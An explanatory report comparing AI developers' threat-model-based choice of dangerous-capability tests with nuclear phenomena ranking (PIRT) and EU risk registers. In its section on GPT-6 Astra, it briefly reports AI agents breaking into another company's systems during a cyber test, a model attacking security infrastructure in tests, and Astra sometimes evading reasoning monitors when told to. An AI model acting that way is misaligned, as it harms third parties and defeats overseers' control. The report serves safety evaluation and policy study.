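# How AI developers choose dangerous-capability tests, compared with phenomena ranking in nuclear safety

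## Choosing what to test when not everything can be tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks without human help or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, run such tests before they release a model. Some governments have set up institutes that run them too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names areas to cover, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy.

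Each item on that list could fill a test programme of its own, so testers have to choose. AI developers mostly start by imagining a route to harm and asking which ability it depends on. They then test their models for that ability and set a level at which they will act. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with reactor accidents but use a different procedure, called phenomena ranking. A panel of experts lists whatever could affect the outcome of an accident, then scores each item on its importance and on how well it is understood.

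### What one test involves

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, without being given a protocol or told which materials to use. Together, the tasks model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

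The researchers wanted to measure marginal uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the pooled results and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a mild hindrance to well over a doubling.

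### Why testers must choose

The trial took 39 sessions of four hours each, or close to 24,000 hours of scheduled participant time, and it covered one kind of actor on one route to harm. It ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time the models tested were more than half a year old. A developer could not repeat the exercise for every new model and every danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI developers, calls such studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them from time to time instead of for each release. Automated question sets take only days, and tests aimed at one critical skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, but both give weaker evidence about what would happen outside the test. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which dangers to test for and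 whether to run a few strong tests or many weak ones.

Computing costs can be high even when a test involves no human participants. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but its cost records are unusually complete. Nine models made 3,069 attempts at a total cost of $125,606, or about $41 an attempt. More than half of the money was spent on problems that at most one model solved. Problems at the limit of what models can do matter most to anyone watching for a new dangerous ability, and they are expensive because models keep working on them without making progress.

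Testers outside the companies face tighter limits. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose models by their estimated risk of having harmful capabilities, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time.

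More money would ease all of this, but legal and safety limits would still prevent developers from testing the full extent of a biological or cyber risk. Even the most realistic simulations therefore use stand-ins, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. In the laboratory trial, for example, the virus task called for a recombinant adeno-associated virus, a common tool of gene therapy. Making a test safe and orderly also removes some of the difficulty. The participants were given an equipped and stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to find.

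### The same limit in reactor engineering

Engineers cannot melt down a full-size power station to study the accident. *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2007, states that severe accidents "cannot be simulated experimentally in their entirety". *Scaling Issues for the Experimental Characterization of Reactor Coolant System* cites impossibility and huge cost as the reasons. Engineers build smaller experiments instead. An integral effect test reproduces the whole reactor system at reduced scale, with electric heaters in place of the nuclear core. A separate-effect test isolates one component or process.

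French researchers studied core melt both by reproducing accidents on a small scale and by testing parts of the process separately. In the 1960s, according to *Nuclear Power Reactor Core Melt Accidents* (Jacquemain, 2023), designers thought their precautions made a core melt impossible. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania ended that belief. Researchers then melted fuel on a reduced scale in Phébus, an experimental reactor in the south of France, and used the tests to check computer models of a full-size reactor. Some of the results contradicted theoretical predictions. Later experiments examined individual questions that the earlier work had left open, such as what happens when operators pour water onto a partly melted core, how the molten mixture of fuel and metal behaves once it escapes, and in what chemical forms radioactive iodine remains inside the containment building.

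Each such question can take an experimental programme to answer, and phenomena ranking exists largely to help decide which programmes to fund.

### The vocabulary

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help or act. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software developers with no security background who use AI to build automated attack tools. The test targets the *bottleneck capability*, the ability whose absence currently blocks such a route to harm. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish their thresholds in a *safety framework*, a policy that names the risk areas and the responses.

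A *risk register* is a maintained list of identified risks, usually with a likelihood, a severity, an owner and a planned treatment for each. It is a general management tool that organisations use for risks such as fraud and flooding as well as AI.

In phenomena ranking, a *phenomenon* is any process, factor or characteristic that can influence the outcome of a scenario. The NRC panel's list includes both the way a steel surface radiates heat and the failure of a shutdown system. The *figure of merit* is the outcome against which a panel judges each phenomenon's importance. For the gas-cooled reactors in the NRC study, the top-level figure of merit was the radiation dose at the site boundary or the release from the building. In *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant* (Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues, 2008), a study of fires in nuclear plants,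 one figure of merit was whether and when a burning cabinet would force operators to leave the main control room.

Every phenomenon then gets two ratings. The *importance rank* is high, medium or low depending on how much the phenomenon influences the figure of merit; the NRC defines high as a controlling influence. The *knowledge level*, also high, medium or low, reflects how well specialists understand the phenomenon, including whether the data and models are adequate. The NRC attaches rough percentages to these levels, with "low" covering anything up to 30% of complete knowledge, though what counts as complete knowledge is a matter of judgement. The finished list is a *ranking table*, which nuclear engineers call a PIRT (phenomena identification and ranking table).

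The fire study shows why each phenomenon is rated for both importance and how well it is understood. Its seven panellists agreed that the rate at which a fire gives off heat was highly important in every scenario. They considered the available models passable for some fires but rated them low for fire in a tray of electrical cables. Nowlen and colleagues gave the highest research priority to items that were important but poorly understood, and lower priority to those that were unimportant or already well understood.

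### The methods side by side

The table shows the usual form of each method, but practice varies, above all in who does the judging. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that staff and outside experts contribute information, but no third party validates the result. For phenomena ranking, the regulator convenes specialists from several institutions, as the NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes. The eleven members of the panel on gas-cooled reactors came from American national laboratories, two universities and the French atomic energy commission.

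| Method | Starting point | Unit of selection | What gets a score | Who judges | What the result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-model method | An imagined route to severe harm | A bottleneck capability | The AI model's ability, against a threshold | The developer's staff, usually with outside specialists | Safeguards, further tests or a halt |
| Risk register | A list of risks that an organisation has identified | A risk | Likelihood and severity | Risk owners and the managers above them | A treatment for the risk and later review |
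| Phenomena ranking | An accident scenario and a figure of merit | A phenomenon | Importance and knowledge level | A panel of specialists | Experiments, better computer models, regulatory guidance |

The fourth column doesn't show how differently the two methods use scores. In the threat-model method, the test produces a score for the AI model, whereas in phenomena ranking a panel scores the phenomena before anyone runs the experiments those scores call for. Developers use a test result to make a decision about a particular model, such as whether to release it. The NRC planned to use its ranking tables to guide further work rather than to judge a reactor. The tables would help it set research priorities, decide which analytical tools to develop, define the test data those tools would need, and review the reactor vendors' safety analyses.

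The two methods only partly overlap. Developers rank dangers by importance when they pick a threat model, but they don't have to record the ranking as a separate score. A ranking panel has no equivalent of the capability threshold.

### Choosing a test, designing it and reading its score

An evaluation can go wrong in its choice of target, in its construction, or in the conclusion that people draw from it. Gekker and colleagues treat choosing the target as a step to finish before designing the test. Suppose a decision-maker worries that software developers at a power company might attack it. A test of general programming skill would be a poor choice, however well built, because these developers can already program. Moving undetected between machines on the company's network is a better target, because they would need help with that.

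A test can be badly designed even when it targets the right capability. For example, to test whether a model can discover unknown security flaws in software, a tester might give it flawed code and ask for hidden text that it can reach only by exploiting the flaw. If the same flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized solution rather than discover the flaw. If the flaw is absent from the training data but described online, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have a connection. Gekker and colleagues present this as a difficulty that test designers have to manage, and no ranking of dangers would resolve it.

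The choice of score also affects how a test is interpreted. In the laboratory trial, the groups with and without AI did not differ significantly in how many people finished the core sequence, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. These results will reassure someone who thinks only finished work is dangerous, but not someone who expects a persistent attacker to get past the last step eventually. Hong and colleagues report both findings and call the benefit modest, which seems fair for the models and novices they studied.

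Low scores need particular care because a model may have refused to answer or underperformed on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check for both. AISI reported in 2026 that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. Even a sound score from a realistic simulation is hard to convert into a probability of harm, and the Frontier Model Forum says developers have no agreed method for doing so.

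Phenomena ranking mainly helps developers choose what to test. Testers could use it to identify a question they had neglected, or to record that nobody knows how to measure something. It would not fix a leaky test or help a developer interpret a score of 60%.

### Where the methods conflict

Applying phenomena ranking to AI raises four disputes. The first is whether the state of knowledge needs its own score, or whether developers already allow for ignorance well enough through safety margins and repeated testing. The second is whether phenomena ranking and AI developers' current approach miss different dangers, since both start from what people can imagine or list. The third is whether a second panel of equally qualified experts would produce the same rankings. The fourth is whether a method developed for reactors suits AI, where evaluators have to deal with adversaries who adapt and models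 that developers replace within months.

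## Developers' method: from a threat to a capability to a threshold

AI developers choose tests by working backwards from the decision to release a model, restrict it or stop training it. A test is worth running if its result could change that decision. Developers also need a method that works without a record of past accidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that companies learn about existing risks from earlier releases, but that some harms may call for safeguards before they have ever happened. Developers have no statistics on such a harm, but they can write a threat model for it.

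### From a decision to a test

Gekker and colleagues, who write as practitioners, divide the preparation into four steps. Their example is a decision-maker who fears that software developers will attack critical infrastructure.

The decision-maker first states how the results will be used, including whether experts will analyse them or an automatic system will turn them into a verdict, and whether anything else will inform the decision. In the example, experts read the results and decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment, considering only the coming year and their own jurisdiction. This narrow scope saves work, because a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario.

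The next step is the threat model, which the testers narrow into risk scenarios. In one threat model, AI gives cybersecurity experts abilities that only nation-states had before. A risk scenario adds a target and a motive. For example, one such expert builds malware comparable to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. In the running example, the decision-maker limits the threat to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure companies. Gekker and colleagues concede that testers often can't list every threat model in advance, and advise refining the list while building the tests.

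The third step is to work out which capabilities would make a critical difference to the attacker. These are usually bottlenecks (the hardest parts of the work) or abilities that let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The attackers here are assumed to be insiders, who know the plant and probably work from inside its network, so researching the target from outside and general programming are not critical. That leaves moving between machines while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

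Finally, the testers set a threshold. Malicious code that basic security software would catch is unlikely to do damage on a monitored network, so one possible threshold is that the model can produce malicious code and move through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security products. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure and to correspond strongly to the threat. They also want experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model has crossed it. Disagreements about where to set the threshold should be settled during design, because arguing after the results are in could stall the decision. The testers then choose tasks at and somewhat around the threshold, so that they can see when a model is approaching it.

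A sceptic can check each step of this reasoning. Someone who thinks outsiders are the greater danger can dispute the insider assumption, and changing it would bring research on the target back into the test programme. Most of the narrowing down happens before anyone writes a test. Gekker and colleagues have no experimental evidence that tests chosen this way predict harm better than others, and leave that validation to future work.

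### How much a model adds

Whether a dangerous capability in a model matters depends on marginal uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. That varies with the attacker's existing skills. A model that explains basic laboratory technique brings a first-year student closer to making a weapon, but it doesn't help a trained virologist, who already knows the technique and lacks other things.

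OpenAI's two biological thresholds, High and Critical, reflect this difference. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention.

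For the High threshold, OpenAI measures a model's help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because, if developers compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every release could look like a small addition even while the total help available to a novice kept growing. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used the internet as it stood in 2025 as its baseline, so its results don't apply directly to OpenAI's threshold.

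A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift, but it is slow. OpenAI relied mainly on question sets for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In the safety document published with the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge people pick up at the bench. It therefore tested the model on four sets of questions about those skills and compared the scores with those of human experts.

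| Question set | Indicative threshold, from expert scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

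The last column gives a cautious upper bound, because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. On the tacit-knowledge set, Astra exceeded the threshold only after the adjustment for refusals. Because scores on three of the four sets are above their thresholds, as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as High, but it says laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

They might well, given the weak effect that Hong and colleagues found, although that study used models a year older than Astra. Beating experts on written questions about failed experiments is some evidence that a model could help a novice in the lab, but the link remains a hypothesis.

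Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for both. This saves effort and is sensible if the two abilities rise together, but it could miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry alone.

### Which capabilities OpenAI tracks

Before any of this, a developer has to decide which areas deserve threat models and thresholds at all. OpenAI has published five criteria for the purpose. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures for every release that the framework covers, if it creates a risk that meets all of them:

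- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools (2021 is again the example date) and no frontier AI.
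- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

Three areas qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Areas that fail a criterion but still worry the company can become Research Categories.

Unlike a plain list of dangers, the criteria give OpenAI reasons to exclude some risks. The net-new criterion excludes harms that people could already cause as easily without AI. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for society to respond. Measurability depends on the state of testing rather than on the danger itself, so a plausible and severe risk can still fail it.

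The most disputed exclusion is persuasion, which was a category in the framework's first version. OpenAI now holds that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing. He grants that society has to provide much of the response to persuasive AI, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. He also points to the old Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief they would normally resist. A capability that strong would seem to meet the severity criterion, so the exclusion seems to depend on the other criteria, which reasonable people could interpret differently.

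For each tracked area, OpenAI sets the two thresholds in terms of what a model could do in the world.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningfully helps a novice to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering cycle alone |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems alone, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal |
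| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by delivering a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Each threshold requires OpenAI to act. At High, OpenAI must secure the model against theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, put safeguards against misuse in place before an outside release. For High cyber capability, it must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

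Developers see this tie between threshold and action as the method's main advantage. A company that has stated in advance what it will do at a given level can't later dismiss that level as unimportant without outsiders noticing. The commitment is still the company's own. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

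### The same derivation at other companies

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its five criteria. In the February 2025 version, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, worked out how someone could cause them, and considered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind uses a similar method. It identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the minimum ability each path requires. Companies that use similar methods can still list different dangers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

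Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, on what it calls if-then commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. The company wanted a way to deal with risks that didn't exist yet but could appear quickly. The models of 2023 were essentially chat windows, and their successors browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

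Anthropic has often revised its thresholds, and its change log (Anthropic, 2026) shows how closely it ties them to particular actors and routes. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, which start from a very different position than a lone novice. It also split its AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic has separate thresholds for existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2), and in May 2026 it revised CB-2 to better match the threat model of concern.

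Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has depended less on whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models together, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, provides for external review of the Risk Reports and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A report on overall risk can include evidence that a single threshold would miss, but it also leaves the company more discretion over how to respond. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

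### The cyber threshold applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows each step from threat model to release decision. The threat is that a model could enable a single attacker to hack military, industrial or OpenAI's own systems. The bottleneck is the skill needed to find zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's makers) and turn them into working attacks on well-defended targets. Few people have this skill, and a model reaches the Critical threshold when it could do the work without them.

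On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

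OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI took these measures in response to both the threshold and the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test.

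Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI doubted the result because in one task the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, published flaw from memory and used that instead. This is the contamination problem that Gekker and colleagues had described. OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed Sol on the new set, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

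The most direct evidence came from trials on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

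Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of findings don't strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI's experts allowed web access and up to 64 subordinate agents for each attempt, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet.

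On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems. Its own trials had covered one browser and one operating system, so it could have argued that Astra should stay at High and cited Irregular's results in support.

OpenAI's response was milder than the word "halt" suggests. It delayed parts of Astra's development, continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement. In a single post, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so Astra was never officially both Critical and under-protected. This can be read as the framework working as intended, since the warning on 7 August gave OpenAI time to build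 the safeguards. However, OpenAI alone judged how dangerous Astra was and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

The threat model shaped the safeguards as well as the tests. OpenAI planned for two routes to harm, a malicious user and a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own. It trained Astra to refuse more requests to guard against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving the model chances to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, with its production safeguards removed, attempted an attack in 56% of those tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also deployed monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its work, but Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers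 told it to try.

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems.

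OpenAI applied version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, to Astra. OpenAI (2026) had reaffirmed that version as its foundation in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. By August the company thought version 2 too narrow and promised to extend it to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the change as a rewrite, prompted by models that were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated back to 2023. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices at the end of September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another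 before public release. It also confirmed that the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety reviews look at alignment and containment as well as capability, so a capability threshold is becoming one input among several.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Critics have long complained that the thresholds are too vague to be binding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. It adds that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. Without a required level of confidence, a company can satisfy its own rule with weak evidence.

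The Astra decision supports part of this complaint. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that experts can apply to a set of results without arguing, but experts could argue about what counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems". The biological tests have numerical thresholds, and Astra scored below them on all four tests of biological prediction and design that OpenAI ran for the Critical level. But for three of the four, OpenAI describes setting an indicative threshold as difficult, and bases the number partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On a test of how well the model predicts the effects of changes to a human protein, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra's best score was 0.40, which would have been a reason for alarm if the experts had suggested 0.40 as the threshold.

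Anthropic has had the same trouble with AI research. One version of its threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Two months earlier it had admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

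Developers mostly deal with vague thresholds by taking precautions before they are sure a model has crossed one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had committed to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical for more than three weeks before deciding, and treats the model as High in biology on evidence the company calls provisional. This reasonably addresses the worry that a vague threshold lets a dangerous model through, provided that the company errs on the side of caution every time. The wording of a threshold does not require that, and each precaution costs money, causes delays and prevents some useful work.

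Another reply is to look for a cleaner measure. In December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

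Even a verified value would solve only part of the problem. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure and to correspond to a threat, but these two demands often conflict. Perplexity is a single number, but it has no direct connection to any attacker or target. A developer could measure a model's perplexity precisely, confirm that it had passed the limit, and still not know whether the model could break into a browser.

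## Risk registers, regulation and public institutes

A developer that starts from threat models tests only for threats that someone has already thought to model. Many risk managers would start with a broad search for anything that could go wrong, then record and analyse each item before deciding which ones deserve tests. This takes longer, but an outsider who sees the resulting list can ask why the company ranked a particular danger fortieth, which would be impossible if the danger had never come up.

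Risk management standards have followed this sequence for years, and the European Union now applies a version of it to frontier AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed how well the sequence transfers to frontier AI and found unsolved problems at every stage.

### What a register row holds

Each row of a risk register needs to list the risk, its likelihood and severity, an owner and a treatment, with enough background for an auditor to retrace the work. Ziosi and colleagues propose that the register document the scope and assumptions of the search for risks, the method used to identify each one, and the changes between versions.

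One of their examples would make a typical row in a risk register. Moderately resourced criminal groups use AI to collect email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, then hold small firms' data to ransom. The risk's owner might be the developer's head of cyber safety, and the treatment might be monitoring accounts for signs of such campaigns. One assumption might be that the groups can reach the model only through the developer's service. If the developer later let anyone download the model, that assumption would no longer be true and the row would need revising.

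A common way to order the rows is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and each pair of scores is based on an assumed probability and loss.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Assumed yearly probability and loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer worm disables hospital systems | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10%, €100 million | €10 million |
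| Criminal groups extort small firms | 4 | 2 | 8 | 50%, €10 million | €5 million |
| An attack shuts down a national power grid | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.2%, €10 billion | €20 million |

The multiplied scores put the attack on the power grid last, but its expected loss is the largest of the three. Going from severity 2 to severity 5 multiplies the score by 2.5 and the loss by a thousand. The order can also change easily. If someone raised the likelihood of the grid attack from 1 to 2, its score would double to 10 and it would move from last to first. Such a one-step disagreement is most likely for rare disasters, because they have the least evidence.

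Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources, both of which are part of choosing between a biology test and a cyber test.

### How organisations fill the list

Engineers have several structured ways to search for risks. In a hazard and operability study, they take each parameter of a system and ask what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. For an AI agent, the parameter might be access to tools, and engineers would ask what the agent could do with more permissions than its designers intended. Fishbone analysis works backward from a bad event to its possible causes. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers divide the system into parts and ask how each could fail.

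These methods suit systems with clear boundaries, which general-purpose models lack. Koessler and Schuett, whose 2023 study the review cites, consider fishbone analysis useful for frontier AI but unsuitable for risks that arise from interactions, such as competition between developers. They also recommend using published taxonomies of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but caution that a long taxonomy can look complete when it isn't.

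Incident databases can add cases that nobody imagined. But most depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. They also include only events that have already happened.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to meet these duties, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with the European Commission due to begin enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

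The code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is meant for the most advanced models only. Its drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would fall under it. Those that sign must assess four specified risks for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

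Companies must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on outside research, what they know about their own and similar models, incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. They analyse the nature and source of each risk, then keep those that their model poses. Suggested ways of gathering information include literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels, and interviews with members of the public, including vulnerable groups.

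For each risk on the final list, the company writes scenarios and tests the model. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, to reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. The company then models how the risk could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity. It can give the estimate as a pair of ranges in percentages and euros, but a single word such as "moderate" is also enough to comply.

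The company must then set risk tiers, which resemble developers' capability thresholds. It must define them at least partly by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. For risks other than the four specified, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

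The company can proceed only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that the tests missed or that the model gains after the assessment, and for safeguards that people might get around. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again from identification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that repeats until every identified risk is acceptable.

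OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if it can measure the risk, whereas under the code a company must start with the four specified risks and then find a way to measure them.

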